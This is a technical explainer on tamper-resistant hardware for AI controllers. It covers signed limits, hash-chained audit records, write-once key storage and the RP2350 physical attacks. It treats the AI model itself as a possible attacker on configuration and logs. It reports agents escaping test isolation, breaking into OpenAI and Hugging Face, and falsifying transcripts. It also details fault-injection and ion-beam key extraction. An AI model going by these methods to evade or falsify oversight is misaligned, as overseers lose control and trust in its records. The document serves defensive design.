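# Tamper-resistant hardware for AI controller configuration and audit records

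## The controller, its configuration and records, and who attacks them

An AI controller is the computer that stands between an AI model and whatever the model acts on. It checks each of the model's commands against its configuration, passes the command on or refuses it, and records the outcome. Attackers can target the settings that limit the model and the records that people later use to work out what happened. Software alone protects these poorly, because whoever takes over the software can usually rewrite them with the same access. Designers therefore back the protection with hardware, chiefly through write-once key storage, memory that keeps executable code apart from data, and hash-chained logs.

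In a water-treatment plant, for example, a model chooses how fast a pump runs, and a safety engineer has set a limit so that the controller forwards only commands below 40 litres a minute. The engineer has digitally signed the file that holds this limit, so the controller can verify that the engineer approved exactly this file. When the model sends "set flow to 35", the controller forwards the command. If the model then sends "set flow to 55", the controller refuses and the pump stays at 35. The controller writes a record in both cases.

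Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, use "controller" in the same sense. In their design for a self-driving car, the controller connects to the steering, motors and brakes, while the model runs on a separate machine and can affect the car only through commands to the controller. Their checking program can also replace a bad command with a safe one, for example by reducing an excessive steering angle to the permitted maximum. In a small trial, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, planned routes across grid maps. Without the checker, it succeeded in 90% of runs on 3×3 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. With a checker that returned each illegal move for another attempt, it succeeded every time. This is decent evidence that checking and retrying catches ordinary mistakes, but nobody attacked the checker in that trial. In a separate trial, the researchers altered the rule file, and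 the operating system blocked access to it.

The same arrangement exists purely in software. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a platform for AI agents (programs in which a model acts by calling tools). Its policy engine runs outside the agent, inspects each call and either forwards it or returns an error. The closest industrial equivalent is the programmable logic controller, the small computer that runs a pump or a valve. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, reports that some of these controllers already run small predictive models, while large language models typically work at higher levels, on business networks. Having a language model command a pump directly would go somewhat beyond that practice.

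### What counts as configuration

Configuration is everything that sets the controller's behaviour without being part of its program. For the pump it includes:

- **Limits and rules.** Flow below 40 litres a minute, and perhaps no flow at all while the tank is empty.
- **Tool permissions.** The model may set the flow and read the tank level. It may not open the drain valve.
- **The digest of the model's weights.** The weights are the numbers that training produced. The digest is a short fingerprint computed from them, by which the controller can tell the approved model from any other.
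- **The system prompt**, the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of other input.
- **Authorised keys**, which determine whose signature the controller accepts on a new limit.
- **Logging settings**: what the controller records, and where it sends copies.

Most of the items on this list can change while the model stays the same. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make this point about AI agents generally in *AI Identity*, noting that an attacker can inject text into a system prompt, steal credentials or abuse access to tools without touching the weights. Verifying the model therefore leaves the other items unchecked.

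The authorised keys and the logging settings may be the configuration entries most valuable to an attacker. An attacker who adds a key to the authorised list can sign any limit from then on, and every later check will succeed. Turning logging off stops records from being made, so the attacker has none to delete. STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information* reproduces a control from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US standards institute's catalogue of security measures. The control counts log settings as audit information and requires them to be protected along with the records.

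### What a record has to show

A useful record lets someone who was not there reconstruct the event. Under the NIST catalogue, a record should contain six things, listed in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it. For the pump, a record might read: at 14:02:07, at pump 3, the model, identified by its digest, requested 55 litres a minute, and the controller refused the request.

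This would be enough for a log-in or a file access, but a decision under a rule needs the rule recorded as well. An investigator who finds "set flow to 55: allowed" cannot tell whether the controller malfunctioned or whether the limit that afternoon was 60. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, therefore binds each recorded decision to the digest of the exact policy text behind it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) shows that a third party can then rerun the check from the recorded inputs and see whether the decision was right, provided the check is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same answer. CISA warns that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce, even where regulators require one. This is less difficult for a controller because, although the model's reasons for asking for 55 may stay obscure, the controller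 only compared two numbers.

It is also safer for the controller to write the record before it releases the command, because a power failure between the two steps could otherwise leave a running pump and no record. Beshane measured the median time per decision on a current Apple processor with four parallel workers. It was 0.14 milliseconds when the signed record had only reached the operating system's buffer, and 16 milliseconds when the program waited for storage to confirm it. The difference would matter for a service that handles thousands of requests a second, but not for a pump.

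None of this ensures that a record is true. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an agent's signed record of its actions to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. The record may be accurate and complete, but every field in it comes from the software whose integrity is in question. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because parties other than the operator build and seal it and control when it can be read.

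### Four attackers

What matters most about an attacker here is what they can reach. The table sorts them that way, with the pump as the example.

| Attacker | Reach | Gain from changing the configuration | Gain from changing the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker, or the model itself | Whatever software and network connections allow | A standing permission: with the limit at 90, the controller itself passes the dangerous commands | Hides the break-in, or a long series of refused attempts |
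| Insider with administrator rights | The operating system, the files, often the backups | Runs the pump past its safe limit, or adds a personal key for later use | Deletes the traces of the change, or makes the model look responsible for an accident |
| Someone holding the device | The circuit board, memory chips and power supply | Frees the device from its limits, or puts back an older, laxer configuration | Shows an inspector or insurer a clean history |
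| Maker or authorised signer | The signing key, and the program before it ships | Gives every controller of that type a bad limit that passes all checks | Ships a program that omits or falsifies entries from the start, for instance to hide a defect |

The model belongs in the first row even when no outsider is involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, all from agents involved in the episode, contained falsified passages, though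 only small ones. A designer should therefore expect attempts to tamper with the log as well as the limit.

Wang and colleagues base their whole argument on this software attacker, which they assume has unlimited intelligence. They name six things it might attack: the rule files, the checking program, the module that makes signatures, the operating system, the trusted computing platform underneath, and the private signing key. They then offer a proof that no unacceptable command can get through. The proof holds under its assumptions, but they are strong ones. It assumes that people have written adequate rules, and it excludes physical attacks, so it does not cover a thief, a repair technician or an owner with the device on a workbench. It also relies on signature checks when code loads, and those checks accept a genuine operating system even if it has bugs.

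An administrator already has legitimate access, so they don't need to exploit a bug, and their motive may be as ordinary as meeting a production target. Beshane states that the prototype offers no defence against someone with full control of the machine who replaces code, keys, logs and the verifier's settings together. The rows of the table also overlap, because the controller cannot distinguish a remote attacker who has an administrator's password from the administrator.

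The maker can distribute malicious code without being dishonest. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* cites the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian hackers compromised a software company's process for packaging its product. The company then distributed the malicious code to 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies, and the hack went unnoticed for 14 months. Checking the signature would not protect a customer from such an attack, because the maker's signature is genuine. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring several signers, any M out of N, before a rule takes effect. One corrupt or careless signer could not then approve a rule alone, provided that the signers check what they sign.

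### Hashes, MACs, signatures and roots of trust

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a digest of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. If someone changes the pump's limit from 40 to 90, the file's digest changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the original digest. A controller that holds the old digest can therefore detect the change. But computing a digest requires no secret, so anyone who can overwrite both the file and the stored digest can hide the change by storing a new digest. This is why Beshane trusts the plain checksums in the prototype's log files only to detect accidental or unsophisticated damage.

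A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key to the calculation. Suppose the pump's flow meter and the controller share a key. The meter sends "38 litres a minute" with a tag computed from the message and the key. An intruder on the cable can change 38 to 20 but cannot compute the matching tag. Guessing the key is impractical. Wang and colleagues calculate that eight billion people with a 128-core processor each would need about 6 × 10<sup>47</sup> years to find a 256-bit key. The intruder can still resend yesterday's message with its valid tag, so each message also needs a counter or a fresh random number. The controller can use the MAC to check that a message came from the meter, but the MAC cannot prove this to an outside investigator, because the controller holds the same key and could have made the tag itself.

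Digital signatures remove that ambiguity by using a pair of keys. The engineer's private key makes the signature, and the matching public key, which anyone may have, can only check it. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, an offline computer calculates the digest of the rules, and a chip in a USB key signs the digest with a private key that never leaves the chip. Someone then copies the rules and the signature to the controller over any channel. The controller recalculates the digest and uses the public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if anyone changed 40 to 90 on the way, but it does not catch an error made before signing, such as the engineer typing 400 by mistake.

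The check now depends on the public key being genuine. If the key sits in an ordinary file, an attacker can sign a limit of 90 with their own private key, replace the public key with the matching one, and pass the check. For this reason, Beshane's verifier never accepts a key merely because it arrives with a signature; the auditor has to obtain the key independently. A controller alone in a pump house has no auditor on hand to do this, so it needs a built-in root of trust, a component that all the other checks depend on but cannot verify.

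One common choice is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that accumulates digests of the software as the machine starts and signs reports about them. Sokolov tried this with a software imitation of a TPM. The check passed with the expected model digest and failed with a different one, which represented a swapped model. An imitation can show that the steps work together, but it doesn't test how well a real chip withstands attack. Sokolov concedes that even with a real chip, the operator still has to trust the vendor, who is one of the four attackers.

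### Resisting, showing and responding to tampering

Hardware can resist tampering, reveal it, or respond to it, and product descriptions often fail to distinguish between these. Tamper-resistant hardware makes alteration hard. For example, the pump's controller might hold its public key in memory that no command can rewrite. Tamper-evident hardware allows alteration but leaves evidence of it, such as a broken seal on the housing or a digest that no longer matches. Tamper-responding hardware acts when it detects an attack. For example, lifting the lid might open a switch that makes the chip erase its secret keys, so that a thief can no longer pass the controller off as the original.

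Which of these a designer needs depends on how soon tampering causes harm. A raised limit can do damage within minutes, and a broken seal found by an inspector next month won't help the people downstream, so the limit needs tamper resistance, or at least a check before the controller uses it. For records, evidence of tampering is often enough. An investigator who sees a gap in the log knows not to rely on it, but someone has to check the log, and detecting the gap doesn't restore the missing entry. If the controller responds to tampering by erasing its keys, the designer also has to decide what the pump does afterward, because an attacker who only wants to stop the water could trigger the erasure on purpose.

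## Write-once key storage

The controller's signature checks depend on a trusted public key, so that key must be stored where software cannot overwrite it. Write-once memory is a small block of storage inside the chip whose bits can change in only one direction, so an attacker who takes over the software still can't replace the key with their own. The same block usually also holds the switches that disable the chip's debugging port and a secret unique to the chip, which the controller can use to prove its identity.

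### Fuses and antifuses

A silicide electromigration fuse is a narrow strip of polysilicon, the material of transistor gates, topped with a thin layer of silicide. Silicide is a compound of metal and silicon that conducts much better than polysilicon, so it carries most of the current. To write the bit, the chip forces a large current through the strip, which pushes the silicide toward one end until a gap opens. From then on, the current has to cross bare polysilicon. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, cite a measured rise in resistance from 150 ohms to more than 3,000. The strip still conducts after writing, so the chip reads the bit by sensing whether the resistance is low or high.

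An antifuse starts as an insulator. Applying roughly 6 to 10.5 volts ruptures the insulator and leaves a permanent conducting path. Modern antifuses typically use the gate dielectric, the film between a transistor's gate and the channel beneath it, as the insulator. This film can be as thin as a nanometre.

Zonenberg and colleagues took apart the antifuse memory of the RP2350, a low-cost microcontroller from Raspberry Pi. Each bit is a single transistor. Its gate connects to the word line, which runs along the row, and one end of its channel connects to the bit line, which runs down the column. The insulating film between the gate and the channel is thick near the bit line and thin at the far end. To write a 1, the chip grounds the bit line and raises the word line to a high voltage, which breaks the thin film and leaves the thick film intact. To read the bit, the chip turns the word line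 on and holds the bit line weakly at zero. In a written cell, current flows from the word line through the break and along the channel to the bit line, raising its voltage, and the chip reads a 1. In a blank cell, the bit line stays at zero.

The memory's external supply is only 3.3 volts, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 product brief*. A circuit on the chip, called a charge pump, generates the higher voltage for writing, so the chip can write its own antifuses long after it has left the factory. An owner may need this to retire an old key, but malicious software could misuse it. The *Programmer's Guide* for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, therefore requires a way to switch off writing in the field.

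Designers could also keep the key in other kinds of memory:

| Memory | Who sets the contents | Later changes | Drawback for a trusted key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | The chip factory, in the circuit pattern itself | None | Every chip gets the same contents, so it cannot hold a secret unique to one device |
| Flash | Anyone with write access, at any time | Erasing and rewriting | An attacker who gets write access can replace the key |
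| Battery-backed memory | Anyone with write access, at any time | Rewriting, or instant erasure | The key disappears when the battery dies |
| Fuses or antifuses | The factory or the owner, after manufacture | From 0 to 1 only | Mistakes are permanent |

Fuses are also cheaper to make than flash. Zonenberg and colleagues note that flash requires eleven additional masks in a 90-nanometre process, whereas modern fuses and antifuses need none. Many small processors therefore have no built-in flash and load their program from a separate flash chip, which a thief can desolder and copy.

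Battery-backed memory suits tamper-responding designs for especially sensitive equipment because a circuit can wipe it instantly. It is a poor place to store an unattended pump controller's trusted key, because the controller could not check signatures once the battery failed.

### What "write-once" does and does not mean

In write-once storage, each bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. A value made of several bits can therefore still change after it is written. For example, 0101 can become 0111, though never 0001. If those four bits were a permission setting, an attacker could change the permission without reversing any earlier write.

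How much an attacker gains by changing 0s to 1s depends on the stored value. A root key digest is the fingerprint of the public key that the chip accepts as its highest authority. It typically has 256 bits, and about half of them are 1s. To substitute their own key, an attacker would need one whose digest has a 1 in each of the roughly 128 places where the original has one. A random digest meets this condition with a probability of about 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>, or 3 in 10<sup>39</sup>, so finding such a key by trial and error is infeasible. The attacker can still add a single 1, after which the digest matches no key and the controller rejects all software.

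The secret is more exposed. If the chip derives a key pair from its secret and gives out the public half on request, an attacker who can write single bits can recover the secret. The attacker sets the first bit to 1 and requests the public key again. If the key has changed, the bit was a 0; otherwise, it was already a 1. After repeating this for every bit, the attacker can load the original secret into a counterfeit. The attack destroys the original chip's identity, but that may not matter to a thief.

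One remedy is to store each bit with its complement, writing 0 as 01 and 1 as 10, so 0101 becomes 01 10 01 10. To change the third digit from 0 to 1, an attacker would have to turn 01 into 10, which requires clearing a bit. They can only set the remaining 0, giving 11, which the chip treats as proof of tampering. The bit-by-bit attack on the secret then fails at the first write that changes a bit, because the chip stops. The scheme needs twice as many bits and works only if the chip checks the pairs before using the value. It doesn't prevent sabotage, since an attacker can stop the controller by creating one invalid pair.

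A lock bit prevents the extra write. Once the bit is 1, the memory's control circuit rejects all further writes to the region, and nobody can set the bit back to 0. OpenTitan uses a 64-bit digest of the region instead of a lock bit. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, a region accepts no more writes once its digest is nonzero. For regions that control hardware or hold secrets, the chip also recomputes the digest at irregular intervals while it runs. If the result doesn't match the stored digest, the chip raises an alarm and falls back to safe default values.

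The control circuit enforces a lock, but the cells underneath remain writable, so an attacker who gets past the circuit can still add 1s. It therefore makes sense to combine a lock with coding that reveals an extra write.

#### Values that have to change

Ordinary error correction is poorly suited to values in write-once memory that must change during the device's life. An error-correcting code stores extra check bits calculated from the data. When a data bit changes from 0 to 1, some check bits may need to change from 1 to 0, which is impossible. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* warns that the check will most likely fail after two such changes to the data. The document is part of Caliptra, an open design for a security block that manufacturers build into larger chips.

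As an alternative, Caliptra recommends storing several copies of a bit, usually three, and counting it as 1 if any copy is 1. This suits a bit that marks a key as revoked, because the key stays revoked even if two copies are hard to read, but one stray 1 could revoke a good key. The RP2350 takes a majority vote among three copies for the bits that lock its memory pages, according to Embassy, an open-source software project for microcontrollers. A majority vote tolerates one wrong copy, whether it reads 0 or 1.

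Counters also can't use ordinary binary, because going from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, which clears a bit. Designers instead fill in bits from one end, so that 1, 2 and 3 become 001, 011 and 111. Such a counter can rise only as many times as it has bits. CHIPS Alliance assigns 128 bits to one of Caliptra's version counters, enough for more than ten years at one step a month. These counters let a controller reject an old program that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

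### The memory map of a real chip

OpenTitan's write-once memory has 2,048 bytes. The project publishes the position of every item in it:

| First byte | Size in bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | Area for factory tests |
| 64 | 368 | Chip maker's settings, including calibration and minimum software versions |
| 432 | 712 | Owner's settings, mostly for alarms |
| 1,144 | 472 | Eight public keys for checking software |
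| 1,616 | 40 | Status of each of those keys |
| 1,656 | 72 | Device identifier and manufacturing status |
| 1,728 | 16 | Hardware switches, including one for debugging |
| 1,744 | 40 | Tokens for opening and closing test access |
| 1,784 | 88 | Seeds for the keys that scramble other memories |
| 1,872 | 88 | Repair token and device secret |
| 1,960 | 88 | Life-cycle state and number of state changes |

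The chip's own start-up settings take up more than half of the space. The device secret, which OpenTitan calls the creator root key, takes 64 bytes because the chip stores it as two 32-byte shares.

The debugging switch and the life-cycle state matter most when an attacker has physical access to the controller. Engineers use a debugging port to halt the processor and to read or change its memory. If the port is open, an attacker could use it to raise the pump's limit in working memory after the controller has checked the signature. The chip manufacturer Microchip lists disabling the port as a typical use of its write-once memory.

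A maker may have to examine a device that comes back broken, so it can't close every port for good. OpenTitan handles this with a life-cycle state, which records whether the chip is in testing, in normal use or under repair. The region that holds the state is the only one that nobody can lock, because a working device must always be able to move to the repair state. Only a dedicated circuit, not software, can write to this region, and OpenTitan specifies that the circuit needs a valid secret token before it moves the chip into the repair state. The token has 128 bits, so guessing it is impractical, but a stolen token would reopen the device, which makes the maker's repair department a target.

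The chip also has to cope with errors in reading the memory. An attacker who disturbs the power supply at the right moment might make every bit read as 0, or every bit as 1. OpenTitan therefore advises using both patterns to represent invalid or inactive settings wherever possible. For example, a debugging switch should not treat all zeros as "open".

### Why the chip stores a digest

The RP2350's memory is larger than OpenTitan's. It has 4,096 rows of 24 bits, or 98,304 bits (12 KiB) in total. With error correction, each row holds 16 bits of data, which reduces the capacity to 8 KB. IOActive (2025), the security company where Zonenberg and colleagues work, gives the same 8 KB figure.

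The limit of 40 litres a minute would easily fit in the memory, but the full configuration, with a long system prompt, might not. Storing a digest of the configuration would solve this, because a 256-bit digest fills 16 rows with error correction, whatever the size of the configuration. But each new configuration would then need 16 fresh rows. Even if the chip stored nothing else, the memory would be full after 256 versions, which is under nine months if an engineer adjusts the limit every day.

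A digest of a public key takes the same 16 rows and does not need to change when the configuration does. Whoever holds the private key can sign any number of configurations of any length, or sign a certificate that lets the safety engineer do so. The chip only needs to check that the public key matches the stored digest.

The key can sit in ordinary flash next to the software. The chip calculates the key's digest and compares it with the stored one, so a substituted key fails the comparison. Storing the digest saves a lot of space with newer signature methods meant to withstand quantum computers. According to CHIPS Alliance, a public key for one of these methods, ML-DSA-87, is 2,592 bytes, which would occupy almost a third of the RP2350's rows, while Caliptra's digest is 48 bytes. OpenTitan stores whole keys, but they are only 64 or 32 bytes each, so a digest would save little.

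### Integrity and secrecy

The root key digest needs integrity but not secrecy, because reading it would not help an attacker sign a bad limit. To use the digest in an attack, they would have to change it.

The device secret needs both. Its main use is to give the chip an identity that others cannot copy. In Caliptra, the memory holds a scrambled 512-bit seed. When the chip powers up, its hardware unscrambles the seed, derives a key pair from it and immediately clears the unscrambled value. The maker issued a certificate for the public key at the factory. When the water company's server sends a random number, the real controller can sign it with the private key. A counterfeit running the same software can't produce that signature without the secret, so an attacker can't use it to send the company false pump records under the original's name.

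OpenTitan protects this secret by encrypting it and by blocking software from reading the region that holds it once the factory has locked that region. The encryption key is built into the circuit and is the same in every chip, because the chip has no other permanent place to store a unique one. OpenTitan acknowledges this as a weakness. Someone who worked out the key from one chip could decrypt the stored secrets of every other chip of that design, although they would still have to read each chip's cells. CHIPS Alliance prohibits every part of a chip in normal use, including Caliptra itself, from reading Caliptra's fuses while the chip's debugging port is open.

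Secrecy, however, is harder to guarantee than integrity. Zonenberg and colleagues used an ion beam to read antifuse memory, which manufacturers had claimed for years was very hard to read. They note that the attack extracts secrets but does not bypass the signature check. They advise giving each device its own keys, or using public-key methods that avoid the need to keep a valuable long-lived secret on the device. If all the pumps in a country shared one secret, a thief who read it from one stolen controller could impersonate all the others, whereas with separate secrets the thief could impersonate only the stolen one.

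The owner may also want to destroy the secret, for instance before selling a used controller. Nobody can set the bits back to 0, but the owner can erase the secret by setting them all to 1, as CHIPS Alliance specifies. The device must require authorisation for this, or an attacker could use the same command to wipe a working controller's identity.

### Provisioning at the factory

Provisioning means writing the keys, secrets and settings that turn a blank chip into a particular device. OpenTitan describes roughly the following sequence for a region that holds secrets:

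1. The factory writes each 64-bit word once. The chip first checks that the word is blank and reports an error if it isn't.
2. The factory reads the word back and compares it with the intended value.
3. When the region is complete, the chip calculates its digest and writes that at the end of the region.
4. The factory reads the digest back.
5. The factory restarts the chip, which puts the lock into effect, and checks the digest again.

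A second write to the same word can make the error-correcting code inconsistent and the device useless. If anyone writes to the region between steps 3 and 5, the digest will never match again, and the chip will probably not work after the restart. Interrupting a write can also corrupt the value. The OpenTitan project therefore expects almost all writes to happen in a controlled environment rather than in the field.

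The digest of the root key comes from outside the chip, but CHIPS Alliance allows the device secret to come from the chip's own random number generator, external equipment at the factory, or a mix of the two. Generating the secret on the chip looks safer because no factory computer needs to hold it. With external equipment, a dishonest employee could keep a copy or write the same secret into several chips, and the owner of such a chip would have no easy way to notice.

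When the chip sends its new public key to the maker's certificate service, an attacker who controls the connection could also replace it with their own. The service would then certify the attacker's key as belonging to a genuine device. Write-once memory can't prevent this, because the substitution happens outside the chip.

Caliptra gives the buyer a partial defence against a secret that leaked before delivery. It has two spare 16-byte slots where the owner can write fresh random data. At the next restart, the chip derives a second identity from the original secret and the new data. The water company does this in a secure room when the controller arrives, registers the new identity and then trusts only that one. A thief who copied the original secret at the factory can't calculate the new identity. The company still has to be sure that it is registering the real device, because the thief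 could use the stolen secret to pass off a forgery during registration. A second-hand buyer may find both slots already in use. The controller still works, but the buyer can't give it a new identity this way.

### Revoking and replacing keys

Nobody can overwrite a root key's digest, so designers include spare keys from the start, along with a way to disable old ones, in case a key is lost or stolen.

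OpenTitan has four key slots for each of its two signature methods. Each slot has a status that can go from blank to enabled to disabled, and the designers chose the bit patterns so that each step only adds 1s and keeps the error-correcting code valid. The factory locks the keys, so the maker has to create all the spares in advance. The status words stay unlocked so that keys can be revoked in the field. To stop malicious software from disabling every key, which would permanently disable the controller, OpenTitan requires early start-up code to block write access before the owner's software runs.

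Caliptra needs less space for spare keys because a single 48-byte digest covers a list of keys, for example four for conventional signatures and four for ML-DSA. Each key needs one more bit in the chip to mark it as revoked, or three bits with the recommended copies.

Suppose thieves steal the key that signs the pump controllers' software. The maker signs the current program again with a spare key and sends it to all controllers. Once a controller has installed it, the maker tells that controller to revoke the stolen key. A controller that revoked the stolen key first would reject its own program at the next restart. An offline controller remains vulnerable until someone reaches it. The spares also have to be out of the thieves' reach. Storing them all in one place offers little more protection than having a single key, because thieves could take them all at once. CHIPS Alliance recommends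 generating some of Caliptra's signing keys in separate hardware modules at distant locations.

A device may eventually run out of spares, and the result depends on whether the last key is lost or stolen. If it is lost, the installed software keeps running and its signature remains valid, but nobody can sign an update, so any bug that researchers find later stays in the pump. If configuration changes must also be signed with that key, the limit stays at 40 even after the company installs bigger pipes.

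If thieves have the last key, the maker can either leave it enabled, which lets the thieves sign software that every controller will accept, or revoke it, after which the controllers will accept no software and won't restart. Unless the design has blank space for a new key and a trustworthy way to approve it, the only real remedy is to replace the chips. For equipment that stays in service for decades, it seems wise to use the root key rarely. The maker can keep it offline and use it only to sign certificates for the keys used in daily signing, which are much easier to replace.

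Caliptra also lets the owner write the digest of their own key into the chip. The chip then runs only firmware signed by both the maker and the owner. This lets the water company block updates from a careless or dishonest maker. It also stops thieves who have the maker's last key from loading their own firmware, unless they steal the company's key too.

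## Physical attacks on write-once storage

Someone with physical possession of the controller can attack its write-once memory without going through the software. They can cut the chip open and look at the bits, or use fault injection, which disturbs the chip while it runs so that it misreads a setting or skips a check. Attackers usually inject faults with a brief dip in the supply voltage (a glitch), an electromagnetic pulse from a small coil, or a laser.

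Some of the best public evidence on how well write-once storage resists physical attack comes from a contest. In August 2024, Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350 chip and offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from its antifuse memory within a month. Nobody succeeded, so the company raised the prize to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Four entries then succeeded, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, and the company paid the full prize for each. Hextree, a security team that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack. All five require physical access, so none would help a remote attacker or the AI model itself.

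### The task and the chip's defences

The contest chip was set up much like a product ready for sale. It held a 128-bit secret and the digest of a public key, and it ran only programs signed with the matching private key. A signed program then blocked less trusted code from reading the secret.

The chip also has defences against faults. Its four glitch detectors each contain two storage cells that should always match. A glitch tends to change one cell but not the other, and the chip restarts when they differ. A second circuit, the redundancy coprocessor, lets the start-up code confirm that its steps ran in the right order with none missing. If a check fails, the coprocessor halts every processor on the chip.

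The contestants and Hextree later described their attacks together. The equipment in the table comes from *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), and the workarounds are the ones Raspberry Pi offered when it announced the results.

| Found by | Assumption that failed | Equipment | Workaround in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | The chip notices if power fails while it reads its settings | Voltage glitching, on a modified chip | None |
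| Marius Muench | The processor carries out every instruction | Voltage glitching | Switch off one way of restarting |
| Kévin Courdesses | The chip checks the same program that it then runs | Laser, on a chip with its back exposed | None |
| Hextree | The start-up code has locked the memory before a user can reach it | Electromagnetic pulses | Switch off updates over USB |
| IOActive | Nobody can see whether an antifuse is written | Focused ion beam | Store each bit with its complement |

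### Four faults

**Settings read during a power fault.** When the RP2350 starts, a small circuit reads the chip's settings from the antifuses, including whether the debugging port is open. To detect power failures, the circuit also reads a known value, the guard word, close to the important settings. If the guard word comes back wrong, the circuit treats what it read as unreliable. But after its power fails, the memory can keep returning the last value it read. Cullen cut the power just after a guard read, so the circuit received the guard word again instead of the real settings. Interpreted as settings, that word happened to open the debugging port and start a pair of processor cores that lack the chip's main security features. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025) points out that the glitch detectors do not monitor this supply line. OpenTitan's advice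 to treat all zeros and all ones as inactive would not have helped either, since the guard word was neither. A safer guard word would leave everything locked if the chip read it as a setting.

The chip has a special restart mode that runs code at any chosen address without checking a signature, and only signed software may request it. Muench placed his own program in working memory, sent an ordinary restart command over USB, and used a voltage glitch to make the processor skip an instruction. The chip then acted as if he had requested the special mode. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that receives the command, but the routine it calls was written on the assumption that its inputs were already safe. According to Muench and colleagues, the glitch detectors missed the fault because they are calibrated for the chip's usual 150 MHz clock, and the USB code runs on a slower one. Muench spent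 several months on the attack and tried many approaches that failed.

Before running a program, the RP2350 copies it into working memory, calculates its digest and checks the signature. Courdesses injected a fault just before the calculation, so the chip calculated the digest of different data. He had arranged for that data to be a genuine signed program, so the signature check passed and the chip ran his unsigned program. He used a laser because it affects too small an area to set off the detectors. Hackaday's *All the Attacks on the RP2350* (2025) reports that he based the equipment on a 3D-printable microscope stage. Commercial laser stations cost up to $150,000, but Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* describes plans for one that costs about $500 to build. Raspberry Pi said afterward that it had overestimated the cost and complexity of laser attacks.

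Before the chip accepts commands over USB, its start-up code locks the pages of write-once memory that a user must not access. Hextree found that two well-timed electromagnetic pulses could corrupt this step and leave a page unlocked. The chip's detectors are at particular spots and may miss a pulse aimed elsewhere. An unlocked page can also be written to, which makes this the most worrying of the four faults for the memory's integrity. An attacker could permanently disable the controller by adding 1s to a key digest.

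### Reading the bits

IOActive's entry did not involve a fault at all. Zonenberg's team read the antifuses directly, with the chip switched off.

Attackers already had two slow ways to read these cells. They could slice through a cell and photograph the broken film with a transmission electron microscope, which takes about a day and costs several thousand dollars per bit or short run of neighbouring bits. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that extracting a 256-bit key this way would cost over half a million dollars. Attackers could also touch each cell with microscopic needles and measure its resistance, which is cheaper for a short key in a known place but impractical for a whole memory.

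The new method, passive voltage contrast, reads many cells in one image. The researchers removed the chip's package and the wiring above the cells, then scanned the surface with a beam of positive ions. The beam's charge collects on the word lines and slightly turns on the transistors in the cells, which supplies the power needed to read them. In a written cell, charge landing on the bit-line contact drains away through the broken film and the transistor, so the contact looks bright. In a blank cell the charge cannot drain, and the contact looks dark. An ordinary electron microscope shows no difference between written and blank cells, because its negative charge keeps the transistors off.

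Extracting a key takes about a day of preparation and a few hours on an ion-beam machine. In one test, the team imaged 4,096 cells in roughly an hour. Working out which cell belongs to which address took three days and two practice chips, but later attackers can use the published map. An ion-beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, though a university lab may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or around twice that with an operator. Five hours with an operator would cost about $2,000, not counting the preparation. The attacker loses the chip, and Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) warns of a moderate chance of destroying it before the bits are read.

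#### The limit and the remedy

The method cannot always recover individual bits, because cells on the RP2350 come in pairs that share a contact, and the contact looks bright if either cell is written. The image therefore shows the OR of two rows. A dark contact means that both bits are 0, but a bright one could mean 01, 10 or 11. If two random 128-bit keys sit opposite each other, the image reveals only about 32 bits of each, which leaves far too many combinations to try. But if the opposite row is blank, the image shows the whole key. Zonenberg and colleagues expect this to be common, because the chip sets access permissions page by page and many products will give a key its own page.

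Owners of existing chips can counter this imaging attack by writing the complement of each bit into the other cell of its pair. Every pair then contains exactly one 1, so every contact looks bright and the image does not reveal the data. This is the same coding that reveals extra writes, except that the two halves must share a contact, which on the RP2350 means placing them 32 rows apart.

Storing complemented data may not protect a secret forever. An ion beam can also cut and add wiring, and the researchers think this could let them read the two rows separately. Raspberry Pi therefore recommends storing a larger block of complemented data and calculating the secret as a hash of the block. If an attacker could tell the two cells of a pair apart with 99% accuracy, about three bits of a 256-bit key would be wrong, and a computer could find them by trial. In a block of 4,096 pairs, about 41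 would be wrong, and there are more than 10<sup>98</sup> ways to choose which. A single remaining error changes the whole hash, so the attacker can't correct the bits one at a time. Hashing only adds work for an attacker who can read every pair perfectly.

#### Power measurements

An attacker may be able to get a key without opening the chip, by using a side-channel attack. A processor's power consumption varies slightly with the bits of the key it is using, and an attacker who records hundreds of thousands of runs can sometimes calculate the key from these variations. The RP2350's decryption software defends against this by splitting each sensitive value into random parts and shuffling the order of operations.

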